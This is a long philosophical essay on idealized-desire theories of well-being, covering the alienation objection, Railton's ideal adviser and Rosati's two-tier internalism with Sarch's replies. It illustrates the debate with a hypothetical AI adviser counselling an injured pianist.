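# Idealized verdicts and the endorsement of the actual person

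## Why a person may not care about what her idealized self approves

In philosophy, "well-being" means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. According to one large family of theories, a thing is good for a person because she wants it, or would want it under the right conditions. These theories add the conditions because people often want things out of ignorance or confusion. On a full-information account, the most influential theory in this family, what is good for a person is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed and rational. This hypothetical version of her is an idealized evaluator, whose verdict determines what is good for the actual person.

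*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being. Later philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton, developed or endorsed versions of the approach.

A well-known difficulty with this approach is that a real person may learn what her idealized self would approve and be unmoved by it. Philosophers call this alienation. It matters to designers of AI advisers too, because some proposed standards for AI advice depend on the approval of an idealized judge.

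### The mistakes that idealization corrects

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain why, and he acts rationally relative to that false belief. Williams still concluded that the man has no reason to drink it and only thinks he has. On Williams's view, a desire gives no reason if it exists only because of a false belief (the man wants to drink what is in this bottle), or if the person is wrong that the act would satisfy it (he wants gin, and this is not gin). Williams was writing about reasons for action, but defenders of full-information accounts apply the same thought to well-being.

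Most of the mistakes are less dramatic. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Ignorance can also leave a person without a desire that would serve her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, for example, may not want it even though she would love it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no consciousness, and he would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. Williams added failures of imagination. A person may favour some development because he has never imagined living with it, and may lose the desire once he does.

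All these cases support the same repair, which is to give the person the missing knowledge and see what she wants then. Sobel defends it against David Enoch's charge that a theory founded on desire has no good reason to appeal to idealized desires instead of actual ones. He argues that information lets a person's desires respond to what an option would really be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, all without any view about which flavour ought to win.

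Loeb (1995) found two intuitions in full-information theories. One is that a person's good must be linked to her own motivations. The other, which he called the epistemic intuition, is that her informed motivations are better than her uninformed ones. These intuitions can conflict, because the more knowledge a theorist gives the idealized self, the less it may resemble the actual person, whose motivations her good must be linked to.

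### Railton's ideal adviser

The simplest way to use informed desires would be to ask what the improved person wants for herself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why theorists moved on from that question, through a series of definitions:

1. Something is good for me if and only if I desire it.
2. It is good for me if and only if I would desire it with full information about it and its consequences.
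3. It is good for me if and only if I would desire it after learning about, understanding and experiencing all the lives open to me, while reasoning correctly about means and ends.
4. It is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

A strong drug with unknown long-term effects is a counterexample to definition 1. Definition 2 fails because a person can receive information without absorbing it, and because she can learn some facts, such as how a film would affect her, only through experience. Definition 3 changes the person too much. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving difficult theorems. That self's desire to solve a hard mathematical problem has little bearing on a good life for the labourer. In definition 4 the informed self becomes an adviser.

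Railton (1986) gives the fourth definition in *Moral Realism*. He starts with an actual person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his own body, mind, circumstances and history and of the laws that govern them. Railton then asks what the resulting person, A+, would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

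Railton explained that he did not ask what A+ wants for himself because A+ already has all the information there is and has no use for more, while more knowledge could still be good for A. In a post on the web forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give an everyday example. Someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the session times, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no desire to look. Because an adviser's wants for himself reflect his own needs, the question put to him has to be about the needs of the person he is advising.

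Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which he cannot detect by introspection, and milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized self, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how much better Lonnie would feel after drinking them. So Lonnie-Plus would want to drink clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. According to Railton, the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make the liquids good for him and explain why Lonnie-Plus would want this.

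Shemmer doubts that the adviser's position alone guarantees good advice. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, an observer would suspect him of perversely wanting the actual self to suffer, and would not conclude that hard work was good for the actual self. A theorist could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but being benevolent toward someone means aiming at his well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

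Railton considered it a merit of his account that it preserves a link between a person's good and her motivation. Suppose she wants something and wonders whether it is good for her. Her doubt should shrink if she learns that she would still want herself to want it when fully informed and rational, and grow if she learns the opposite. But Railton allowed that a stronger doubt might leave the desire in place, and that even a vividly convinced person would only feel the verdict as counting against acting on it. He also allowed that reason might not require the adjustment, which could be "merely psychological". So on his account, a person could understand the verdict, make no error in logic and still not adjust at all.

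### The alienation objection

In "Facts and Values", another 1986 paper, Railton stated the standard that critics later used against theories like his. He did not think that every normative judgment must resonate with the person it concerns. But he held that what is intrinsically valuable for someone, meaning valuable for that person in itself, must connect with what the person would find to some degree compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". An account that allowed a person's good to leave him entirely cold would, in Railton's view, be "intolerably alienated". Alwood (2023) quotes the passage at length in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*.

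In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo uses the example of a woman named Ann to explain why the remark is appealing. Her job feels tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative and toxic, and her religion only shames and demeans her. It would seem wrong to insist that her job, family and religion are good for her in themselves, even if such things are good for most people.

Whether a full-information account passes Railton's test depends largely on how we read his qualification about being rational and aware. On a strict reading, a person's good need only attract an improved version of her. Railton's own theory can easily meet that requirement, since it identifies a person's good by what her informed self would approve. But the example of Ann is persuasive because of how Ann herself feels about her job and her family. If a person's good must engage her as she actually is,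 a full-information account can fail the test.

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) argued that the verdict of a person's Ideal Advisor may carry no authority for her. The Ideal Advisor is Rosati's name for an imagined adviser with a "birds-eye point of view", which takes in what each of the person's possible lives would be like to live. Rosati observed that people often suppose they could judge their options well from this viewpoint.

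Norlin (1995) sets out the reasoning in a review of Rosati's paper. To comprehend a range of possible lives, the adviser needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. Take someone who freely points out her friends' faults. The adviser can grasp the discomfort this causes only by empathizing with the friends, and may then wish that the person would stop. The person lacks this empathy, so she may not care about the adviser's wish. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie. The actual person has grounds for indifference because the adviser had to become a different sort of person to understand the options. The argument does not depend on her getting a fact wrong.

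According to Shemmer, Rosati argues that a person may accept that her fully informed self would want something for her and still reply that this fully informed person is not really her. Becoming fully informed would also change her personality so much that she could not rule out acquiring repugnant traits. Railton had granted that giving someone the information may disturb the interests a theorist hopes to discover, but he treated this as a measurement problem that calls for caution. For Rosati, it bears on whether the person has any reason to care what her fully informed self would want.

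In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu singles out another of Rosati's objections. People ask what kind of person to be, and their ideals can conflict with their present motivations. Rosati argued that a full-information account cannot handle this question properly because it identifies a person with her current motivational system. In reply, Beaulieu treats the ideals as part of that system.

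Rosati was unsure how widely the argument applied. She did not require the idealized self to be the same person as the actual one in the ordinary sense, and she thought the informed standpoint's judgments can have authority for a person if that standpoint addresses the concerns that led her to seek it. Shemmer adds that the argument depends on internalism about a person's good, the claim that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it under suitable conditions. Rosati went on to specify those conditions. A philosopher who rejects internalism can admit that the person is unmoved by the verdict and still hold that it is true.

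Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which full information means everything there is to know about the options. Rosati might accept a theory that used what the person is capable of knowing. He also regards it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted for them. That seems right, and it limits what the objection can prove. Rosati's argument makes it credible that a person could be indifferent without being mistaken, but gives no idea how common such people are. (She also doubted that a single fully informed viewpoint is possible at all, but the objection about authority does not need that doubt.)

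### An AI adviser and an unmoved pianist

AI designers use the same structure when they count a system's output as right if an idealized judge would approve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that the design of a very powerful AI should start from humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. crazy88 and a co-author compare the individual version of this proposal with the theories of Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton, and argue that it faces several of the same objections. They also note that philosophers use the idealized self to define what is good for a person, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal is a method for finding it with reasonable accuracy.

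In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky discussed a person about to drink a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. An accurate model of her decisions would predict that she drinks it. But a system that can separate what she values from what she believes could replace her beliefs with its own better knowledge, rerun the decision and conclude that she should have water. This conclusion is unlikely to alienate her, because she wanted water all along and would welcome the correction as soon as she heard about the bleach.

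In a harder, invented case, Ines, a pianist with a worsening hand injury, asks an AI adviser whether to keep performing. Her idealized self, who knows how the injury will develop and what each life open to her would be like, would approve of her giving up performing to teach. The adviser tells Ines this and explains the reasons, but she is unmoved. She has no wish to teach, and it makes no difference to her that a better-informed Ines would want her to.

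The man with the petrol would put down his glass if he learned what was in it, but Ines has already heard the explanation. She may have followed it without vividly imagining another ten years on stage with that hand, in which case she still lacks something that idealization would supply. She may also have taken everything in and still not care.

Williams considered someone very like the second Ines. He held that a person can lack any interest in what he needs, and that this lack can survive deliberation without resting on a false belief. If no deliberation from his existing motives could lead him to care, he has no "internal" reason to pursue what he needs, meaning a reason that depends on his own motives. But Williams stressed that these assumptions are strong and that people are seldom likely to think they know them to be true. When people tell a man who denies any interest in his health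 that he has reason to take his medicine, they may well be thinking that at some level he must want to be well. The designer of Ines's adviser is in a similar position, because Ines may give the same answer whether she has not absorbed the reasons or has absorbed them and does not care.

Under the proposed remedy, an idealized verdict settles what is good for Ines only if Ines, as she actually is, could come to care about the verdict or its source. This raises the questions of whether the requirement secures the link between Ines and her good, and whether it brings back the errors that philosophers introduced idealization to remove.

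## What Rosati's two-tier requirement demands

Rosati developed the requirement in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (*Ethics*, 1996). She started from the intuition that a person's good "must not be something alien" to her and has to be "made for" or "suited to" her. Alwood, who quotes the passage, considers this talk of fit plausible but metaphorical, and too vague without further explanation. Rosati spelled it out through a series of formulas, each meant to fix a fault in the one before.

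All the formulas concern what is good for a person, which may differ from what she judges to be good for her. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, distinguishes two kinds of internalism. Existence internalism connects something's being good for a person with her ability to respond favourably to it. Judgment internalism connects her sincere judgment that something is good with her motivation to pursue it. If Ines, the injured pianist, became convinced that teaching was best for her and then felt some pull towards it, that would fit judgment internalism, but she could feel the same pull if her conviction were false. Rosati was defending a form of existence internalism.

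Rosati also used "caring about" broadly, for any favourable attitude, such as wanting, liking or being glad of something. Hawkins explains that "motivation" would be too narrow a term, because people are motivated to do things, and there is often nothing left to do about a good they already have, though they can still appreciate it.

### Why being able to care is too weak a test

According to the first formula, simple internalism, something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. But the meaning of "capable" is unclear. Ines has no interest in teaching, but a hypnotist, a brain surgeon or a few years of indoctrination might give her one. In one sense, then, she is capable of caring about teaching, much as someone who speaks no Finnish is capable of speaking it because she could learn.

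In this sense almost anyone is capable of caring about almost anything. If a surgeon could make Ines love counting the tiles on a bathroom floor, simple internalism would allow that counting tiles might be good for her. The formula excludes very little. It also fails to capture the intuition behind it, since tile counting might suit the woman who woke up after the operation without suiting Ines as she was before.

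Strict internalism closes this gap. On this view, something can be good for a person only if she can care about it without changing markedly. Ines would need a new brain to enjoy counting tiles, so counting tiles cannot be good for her.

Strict internalism has trouble with cases where a person's present state is itself the problem. Someone with severe depression may be unable to care about her friends, or about getting better, unless she first changes a great deal. According to strict internalism, neither her friends nor her recovery could then be good for her. Similarly, a woman whose upbringing taught her that education is not for people like her may be unable to care about it until she has seen much more of the world. Strict internalism would treat the damage her upbringing did as a limit on what could be good for her.

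Adjusting how much alteration counts as "marked" does not help, because the kind of change matters and strict internalism measures only the amount. Recovery from depression can change nearly everything about how a person feels, while a hypnotic suggestion might change only a single taste. Yet most people would trust the recovered person's attitudes more than the hypnotized person's.

Rosati's intermediate formula, which drops the limit on altering the person, is that something can be good for her only if she would care about it under appropriate conditions. Presumably recovery from depression counts as an appropriate condition and hypnosis does not, but the formula includes no rule for distinguishing appropriate conditions from inappropriate ones.

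A defender of a full-information account would say that the appropriate conditions are full information and full rationality. But Rosati had argued a year earlier that a person may be indifferent to what she would want after so large a change. A philosopher could instead define the appropriate conditions as those under which a person recognizes what is good for her. The formula would then be safe but useless, because nobody could identify the conditions without already knowing what was good for her.

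### The two tiers

Rosati's solution was to apply the same intuition to the conditions as well. A person's good must not be alien to her, and neither must the standpoint from which she would care about it. In paraphrase, two-tier internalism states that something, X, can be good for a person only if:

1. she would care about X for her actual self if she were under conditions C and were considering her actual self's circumstances as someone about to enter them; and
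2. conditions C are such that, under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would care about for her actual self under C.

"C" stands for some set of improved conditions, which the formula does not specify. "Ordinary optimal conditions" are, roughly, the best conditions a person can normally reach for thinking about her own good.

The first tier closely follows Railton's ideal adviser. An informed Ines might find the question of the injured hand remote if she were only observing it, so she has to consider it as someone who will soon have that hand.

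The second tier requires that Ines would care about the fact that she would want herself to teach if she were under C. It does not require her to care about teaching itself, now or under ordinary optimal conditions. She might feel no attraction to teaching and still be troubled to learn that she would choose it for herself if she knew how each of her possible lives would go. Similarly, a smoker may have no desire to stop but be bothered that he would want himself to stop if he could grasp what the disease is like.

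Hawkins describes the result as an indirect link between a person and her good. The link would be direct if she responded favourably to the thing itself. If she does not, she may still care about what her ideal self would want. If she saw that her ideal self would want her to do something, she would have some motivation to do it. That motivation might be weak, and other desires might outweigh it, but it would still be her own and would not depend on anyone first getting her to like the thing.

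Suppose C is the condition of being under hypnosis. A hypnotized Ines might care a great deal about counting tiles and want her actual self to spend her days doing it, so the first tier holds. But if Ines, awake and clear-headed, learned that she would want this under hypnosis, she would almost certainly not care. The second tier therefore fails, and what she wants under hypnosis is no evidence that counting tiles could be good for her.

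For the depressed woman, let C be the condition of having recovered. If she recovered, she would want her depressed self to have friends and get treatment. Her depressed self, when thinking as well as she normally can, would care that she would want this. Both tiers are satisfied, so friendship and treatment can be good for her even while neither appeals to her. Two-tier internalism therefore allows large changes in a person but still excludes hypnosis. It needs no list of permitted changes, because the person's own concern determines which changes count.

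Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, rejects all five of Rosati's arguments for internalism and thinks the two-tier version is false. But he grants that she gives good reasons for regarding it as the best way to formulate the intuition.

### Ordinary optimal conditions

Rosati defined ordinary optimal conditions as whatever normally attainable conditions are best for reflecting on what to care about for one's own sake. At a minimum, the person

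- is not asleep, drugged or hypnotized;
- is thinking calmly and rationally; and
- is not overlooking readily available information.

The last item requires much less than full information. Ines would have to take in her surgeon's report, which she can read this afternoon, but she would not have to know what ten years of teaching would feel like, because nobody can readily find that out.

Hawkins describes ordinary optimal conditions somewhat differently, as the conditions most people are in most of the time, and she also excludes drunkenness, delusion, intense emotion and clinical depression. Both differences matter. Most people are often tired or distracted and regularly overlook information they could easily find. Ines's first reaction on the evening she hears the advice may count if ordinary optimal conditions are simply the usual ones. But if they are the best she can normally reach,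 she may first need to sleep, read the report and let her panic about the next concert subside. Rosati's word "optimal" favours this more demanding reading.

The explicit exclusion of depression covers a case that the shorter list misses. A depressed person can be awake, sober and calm, make no mistakes in reasoning and know every available fact about her situation, yet still care about nothing, including what she would want for herself if she recovered. If her condition counted as ordinary and optimal, nothing would satisfy the second tier, and the defect of strict internalism would return there. Rosati's list gives only minimum conditions, so she could add the exclusion without changing her definition. A severely depressed person is not in the best state she can normally reach for thinking about her own good. This is harder to establish for someone who has been depressed for most of her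 life, since it is unclear what she can "normally" reach.

### Why the requirement has only two tiers

A critic can object that the formula starts a regress. Rosati counts conditions C only if the person would care, from some other standpoint, about what she would want under C. Ordinary optimal conditions should, it seems, have to pass the same test. Perhaps the person would care about what she would want under ordinary optimal conditions only if she were in some third set of conditions. That set would then have to be tested from a fourth, and so on without end, so no standpoint would ever qualify.

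Rosati replied that ordinary optimal conditions have a different role from the conditions they test. They are the conditions under which people already ask what is good for them and try to work out whose judgment to trust, including their own. Nobody proposes them as an idealization that a person must be persuaded to respect. Someone who wonders whether to heed her fully informed self has to consider the question under some conditions, and she can do no better than the best ones she can reach.

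This reply is reasonable because any conditions a third tier added would be either within the person's normal reach or beyond it. If they were within her reach and better for reflection, they would already be part of ordinary optimal conditions, by definition. If they were beyond her reach, they would be another idealization, and she could ask why she should care about what she would want under them, which is the question the second tier was introduced to answer.

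The reply shows only that a person has no better place to start, not that ordinary optimal conditions are reliable. A sceptic may answer that the best available standpoint could still be a poor one.

Ines may think well enough under ordinary optimal conditions to assess an idealized standpoint, but Rosati still needs that standpoint to determine what is good for her. Under those conditions, Ines does not know how her injury will develop or what teaching would be like for her. If her attitudes under them directly settled what is good for her, the answer would depend on the ignorance that idealization was supposed to correct.

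Judging a standpoint usually takes less knowledge than judging the options. Ines can see that she would judge her future better if she knew the course of the injury, although she does not know it. Similarly, a patient who cannot read a scan can often tell that a radiologist's opinion of it is worth having and that a fortune-teller's is not. Rosati therefore gave ordinary optimal conditions the limited role of testing other conditions.

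The actual person may misjudge the idealized standpoint, just as a patient may misjudge a radiologist. If Ines has never heard of a musician who was glad to have stopped performing, she may dismiss a standpoint she would respect if she knew more. Rosati's conditions do not supply that information when it is not readily available. So some ignorance can affect the second tier, even though the first tier removes it from the assessment of the options.

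### What the requirement leaves open

Two-tier internalism makes passing both tiers necessary, but not sufficient, for something to be good for a person. Informed Ines might want her actual self to keep an expensive promise to an old teacher, and the actual Ines, thinking clearly, might care very much that her informed self would want this. Both tiers would then hold, but keeping the promise may be good for the teacher and bad for Ines. People care about many things for reasons unrelated to their own advantage, and they still do when they are informed.

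This is also the main difference from a full-information account, which tells us what a person's good consists in. Two-tier internalism is, as Hawkins puts it, a proposed constraint on theories of that kind. A philosopher could hold that pleasure alone is good for people and that it is good because of how it feels, and then ask whether pleasure always passes the two tiers. If it does not, she must give up either her theory or the constraint. (Sarch argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with the constraint, which would make it an expensive one to accept.)

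The formula also does not specify a single correct idealization. C could be full information, but it could also be knowing only what the person is capable of taking in, having recovered from an illness, or having tried each option for a year. The second tier excludes any candidate whose results the person would not care about under ordinary optimal conditions, but several might remain. Hawkins describes C more strongly, as "ideally authoritative" conditions under which judgment about one's own good cannot be mistaken, and her main criticism is that people do not agree on which conditions deserve that authority.

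Because C is unspecified, the most natural reading is that X can be good for a person if at least one set of conditions satisfies both tiers. So if Ines does not care what she would want with full information, then full information is the wrong idealization for her in this matter, but teaching may still be good for her. The requirement rules teaching out only if no other conditions satisfy both tiers.

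Finally, the requirement leaves room for goods that a person gets only by not wanting them. A shy man may be at ease in company only when he stops wishing to be, because wishing makes him self-conscious. A theory that required him to want ease to benefit from it would exclude ease from his good. Under two-tier internalism, his informed self can want it for him, and he can care in a general way about what his informed self would want, without wanting to be at ease. It may even be best that nobody tells him what his informed self wants for him.

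### Three versions of Ines

In the earlier example, the adviser claims that it would be good for Ines to give up performing and teach. Here C stands for full knowledge of how her injury will develop and what each life open to her would be like. In every version below, Ines has slept, read the surgeon's report and thought it through calmly, so she is under ordinary optimal conditions.

**Both tiers hold.** Informed Ines wants her actual self to teach. Actual Ines does not want to teach, and the thought of a room of beginners depresses her. But it matters to her that she would want this for herself if she knew what was coming. She reconsiders her plans, unhappy about what she has learned. Teaching can therefore be good for her even though she does not want it. Whether it actually is good for her depends on the correct theory of well-being.

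**Only the first tier holds.** Informed Ines again wants her actual self to teach, but actual Ines does not care. She accepts that the prediction is accurate, but points out that the woman who made it had to acquire a patience with children and an indifference to the stage that she has never had. What such a woman would want for her seems no more relevant to her than a stranger's taste in music. This is the version of the original case in which Ines has taken everything in and remains unmoved. Her informed self's approval does not show that teaching can be good for her. A designer could try a less drastic idealization, perhaps one that adds the medical facts and leaves her temperament alone. If Ines would want to heed the result, and that version of her would also want her to teach, teaching would meet the requirement.

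**Only the second tier holds.** Actual Ines respects what she would want with full knowledge and would gladly be guided by it. But informed Ines does not care about teaching for her actual self. She knows that the work would bore actual Ines within a year and would rather see her compose. So teaching fails the requirement with respect to C. It would fail even if actual Ines longed to teach, because her longing would rest on a view of the work that she would abandon if she knew more. It would also fail if an adviser wrongly told her that her informed self favoured teaching and she agreed wholeheartedly. She would be agreeing out of real concern for her informed self's opinion, but with a false belief about what it was.

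Hawkins remarks that it is extremely difficult to know in any given case whether two-tier internalism is satisfied, and the three versions of Ines show why. The first tier depends on the attitudes of someone who does not exist, and the second on how Ines would respond under conditions she may not be in when anyone asks her.

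## Deciding whether to impose the requirement at all

Besides appealing to intuition, Rosati gave five arguments for internalism. In their basic form, most of them lead only to simple internalism and need a further step to reach the two-tier version. In *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, Sarch (2009) set out the premises of all five arguments and rejected every one. Sarch reached the same verdict in a later journal article, which appeared in print in 2011.

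The dispute matters to someone designing an AI adviser. If two-tier internalism is true, an adviser that recommends something the requirement rules out is wrong about what is good for the user. Otherwise, the adviser may be right even though nothing in the user responds to what it recommends.

### Judgments that guide action

Rosati's first argument starts from judgment internalism. She thinks we need to explain why a person is inclined towards whatever she sincerely judges to be good for her. Sarch finds two candidate explanations in Rosati's text. One is non-cognitivism, the view that calling something good for oneself partly expresses approval of it. This would explain the inclination, because approval involves some motivation. But non-cognitivism seems to imply that there are no real facts about what is good for anyone. It also has trouble with sentences such as "If teaching is good for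 Ines, she should apply for the post", whose speaker expresses no approval of teaching. The other explanation is that only things that can matter to a person can be good for her.

Simple internalism is too weak to connect a person's judgments about her good with her present concerns, because the fact that brain surgery could make her care about something gives her no motivation today. Two-tier internalism should connect them more closely, because it ties her good to conditions whose results she would care about when thinking clearly. Rosati wrote only that judgment internalism "might seem to support" her conclusion.

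Sarch replies that people often judge wrongly. Suppose Ines, the injured pianist, becomes wrongly convinced that running a concert agency would be good for her. According to judgment internalism, she will still feel some pull towards it. Two-tier internalism gives no reason to expect this, because it restricts only what really is good for her. Saying that judgments "normally" motivate does not help, since people make such mistakes under normal conditions. Supposing that everyone believes two-tier internalism does not help either. That belief might explain why people feel motivated, but it would do so equally well if two-tier internalism were false.

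This reply succeeds. A defender could still claim, more strongly, that "good for me" means "what I would want from a standpoint I respect". Even a mistaken judgment might then move Ines, because she would believe that she would want the agency from such a standpoint. But that is a theory about what the words mean, and Rosati proposed only a condition that a person's good has to meet.

### What kind of property goodness is

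Rosati's second argument is about what kind of property being good for someone could be. She argued that value exists only because there are creatures that the world affects and that react to it. In a universe of rocks, nothing would be good for anyone. She inferred that being good for a person must be a motivational property, which Sarch takes to mean one that would attract the person under at least some circumstances. The only alternative seemed to be a non-natural property of the kind G. E. Moore defended, which nobody could detect by observation alone. J. L. Mackie had objected that such a property would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need a special mental faculty to know about it.

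Rosati thought that this argument supported two-tier internalism only indirectly, and she conceded that, when used this way, it depended at least partly on the argument from judgment internalism. So if that second argument fails, the step to two tiers fails too.

Sarch objects even to the basic version. He argues that the choice between a motivational and a non-natural property leaves out a third possibility, which he illustrates with Philippa Foot's work. A person's good might depend on the characteristic capacities and functions of the human species. Facts about these are natural, but a particular person might have no interest in exercising the capacities. Sarch also denies that anything follows from the universe of rocks. There would be no salami without sausage makers, but being salami is not a motivational property. The point does not depend on salami being manufactured, since being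 hairy also requires creatures to exist and is not motivational either.

The appeal to Foot is enough to defeat the argument, even if her view is wrong. An internalist will ask why facts about the species should settle what is good for someone who finds exercising its capacities as empty as Ann finds her job. That is a fair challenge, but it relies on the intuition that the argument was supposed to support. The salami example is weaker, because Rosati was thinking of creatures to whom things matter, and salami depends on creatures in a different way. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good for people in itself, can give a better answer. He can agree that nothing is good for a rock and say that this is because rocks feel nothing. Value would then depend on feeling, but that would leave open whether it also depended on caring.

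### Justifying the claim to her

The third argument is a thought experiment about a woman who could not come to care about a certain thing under any conditions, and who concludes that it is not good for her. Rosati suggested that we have no picture of what evidence could show that she is wrong. If so, nobody can justify the claim that the thing is good for her unless she could care about it. The argument then infers that the claim cannot be true because nobody could justify it.

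Rosati changed the case for the two-tier version. The woman would now care about the thing under some conditions C, but even when thinking as well as she normally can, she could not care that she would. Rosati again asked what evidence could overturn her conclusion.

According to Sarch, the argument uses "justify" in two senses. Justifying a claim to someone can mean convincing her of it. Perhaps nobody could convince the woman that something was good for her if she could not care about it, although Sarch doubts even this, since she might believe that things can be good for people who do not care about them. But whether she can be convinced has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Justifying a claim can also mean giving evidence for it. In that sense, the argument assumes there can be no evidence that a thing is good for someone who could not care about it, which nobody who rejects internalism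 would grant. A hedonist, for example, would offer evidence that the woman enjoys the thing.

Sarch's objection succeeds, and he could have gone further. He accepts that a claim can be true only if every condition needed to give evidence for it holds. This is doubtful, because some exact number of birds crossed a given field on a given day in 1200, although nobody could now find evidence of what it was.

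The thought experiment may instead be persuasive because we imagine talking to the woman, and it would seem wrong to keep insisting on a benefit that she could never care about. We may be right about how to treat her even if she is mistaken about her good.

### "Ought" and "can"

Rosati took her fourth argument from David Velleman. Sarch states it as follows:

1. If something is good for a person, she prima facie ought to care about it, meaning that she ought to unless a weightier consideration stands against it.
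2. If she prima facie ought to care about it, she can care about it.
3. Therefore, if something is good for her, she can care about it.

To support two-tier internalism, "can" must mean that she would care from a standpoint that passes the second tier, not just that a brain surgeon could make her care.

Sarch accepts the first premise and attacks the second. Jack's girlfriend loves Wagner's operas and is unhappy that he finds them tedious. To improve their relationship, he promises to care more about opera, but he could not do so under any circumstances. Promises create prima facie obligations, so Jack has an obligation that he cannot fulfil.

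The example is not decisive, because many people would say that someone who promises to do the impossible is obliged to try, or to apologize, but not to do the impossible thing. Sarch also considers two ways to repair the argument. If "ought" means what a person ought to do all things considered, the second premise becomes more plausible but the first becomes false, because Ines may have weightier reasons not to care about something that would be good for her. If "ought" concerns only her own interests, she ought to bring about the best state for herself that she can, but it doesn't follow that she ought to care about that state. People who strive for happiness often miss it, and some find it only by concentrating on their work or on other people.

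That last reply is weaker if we use Rosati's broad sense of caring, which includes being glad of something, because a person can be glad of her happiness without striving for it. But the broad sense also makes the second premise doubtful. Saying that someone ought to be glad of a thing may mean only that the thing deserves gladness, and a thing can deserve a response that a particular person is unable to give. A great symphony, for example, deserves admiration even from a listener who cannot follow it. So the argument fails, though Jack's promise is not the best reason for rejecting it.

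### Autonomy

Rosati's fifth argument starts from the idea that the good of any creature must suit its nature. Persons are by nature capable of governing themselves by reason, so their good must suit them as creatures with this capacity. Rosati concludes that nothing can be part of a person's good unless it can "enter into her rational self-governance". A person who could not care about a thing could not pursue or cherish it of her own accord.

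This argument is the most natural support for the second tier. Someone who cares about counting tiles only because a hypnotist made her care is not governing herself when she counts them. If a person's good must be something she can pursue while governing herself, it makes sense to ask whether she respects the conditions under which she would care about it.

Sarch thinks this argument is the most promising of the five, but he denies that a creature's good has to suit its nature. He describes Mark, who takes great pleasure in torturing squirrels and cats. Therapy and drugs have failed, and only massive brain surgery could stop him. According to Sarch, losing this fascination would be good for Mark, both in itself and for its effects, but it would not suit his nature at all.

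Here Sarch uses "nature" to mean Mark's own settled inclinations, whereas Rosati meant the capacity for self-government that Mark shares with other people. Losing an incurable fascination that keeps getting him into trouble might suit that capacity very well. Mark might also care, in a calm moment, that a better-informed version of himself would want to be rid of it, in which case losing it could pass both tiers. The change would clearly spare him trouble with his neighbours, but it is less obvious that it would be good for him in itself.

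Sarch makes a more damaging remark in passing. He suspects that people find a thing suited to a creature's nature exactly when they find it good for the creature. If so, judgments about what suits someone cannot independently support conclusions about what is good for her. The reasoning also has a gap, because a self-governing person benefits from many things that play no part in her decisions, such as deep sleep. Rosati could answer that the person would care about sleep if she considered it, but this does not explain why sleep would stop being good for her if she could not care about it. The value of self-government gives us a reason not to force benefits on people, but it does not follow that the things we would be forcing on them are not benefits.

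### Whether any theory could meet the requirement

Even if all five arguments fail, two-tier internalism could still be true. Sarch therefore also argues that it is false, because it is inconsistent with every substantive theory of well-being. A substantive theory says which things are intrinsically good for people. For any such thing, he argues, there could be someone who is unmoved by it from every standpoint that person respects. If two-tier internalism were true, then, no substantive theory of well-being would be true. Sarch holds that some such theory must be true, so he concludes that two-tier internalism is false.

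Sarch starts with the deliberately crude theory that only money is good for people. It fails for Siddhartha, who does not care about money and would not care about it under the conditions he respects. Hedonism fails for Fred Feldman's character Stoicus, who has decided after much soul-searching that he never wants to feel sensory pleasure again. These cases need not worry an internalist, who can conclude that both theories are false.

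Desire-satisfaction theory is a more important test, because it makes a person's good depend on getting what she wants. Sarch imagines Stoicus Jr., who has developed an overwhelming desire that none of his ordinary desires be satisfied. He is calm and intelligent, and he respects what a better-informed version of himself would want. On desire-satisfaction theory, what is good for him is the combined state of wanting something and getting it. But even with better information, he would not want any such state for himself. So two-tier internalism implies that no such state can be good for him, and therefore that desire-satisfaction theory fails.

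Stoicus Jr. still wants to sleep and to meditate, and his informed self wants him to meditate. A defender of the theory could reply that meditation itself is good for him because he wants it, in which case the theory would pass. Sarch answers that this assigns the value to the wrong thing. On a widely accepted principle, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic features. If a woman wants an apple and gets one, her wanting it is not an intrinsic feature of the apple, so the intrinsic value for her must lie in the whole state of wanting the apple and having it.

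The charge of inconsistency depends on this principle, which an internalist can reasonably reject for value *for* a person, because being good for someone is already a relation between a thing and a person. It seems coherent to say that music is good for Ines for its own sake, and that her feelings about it make it so.

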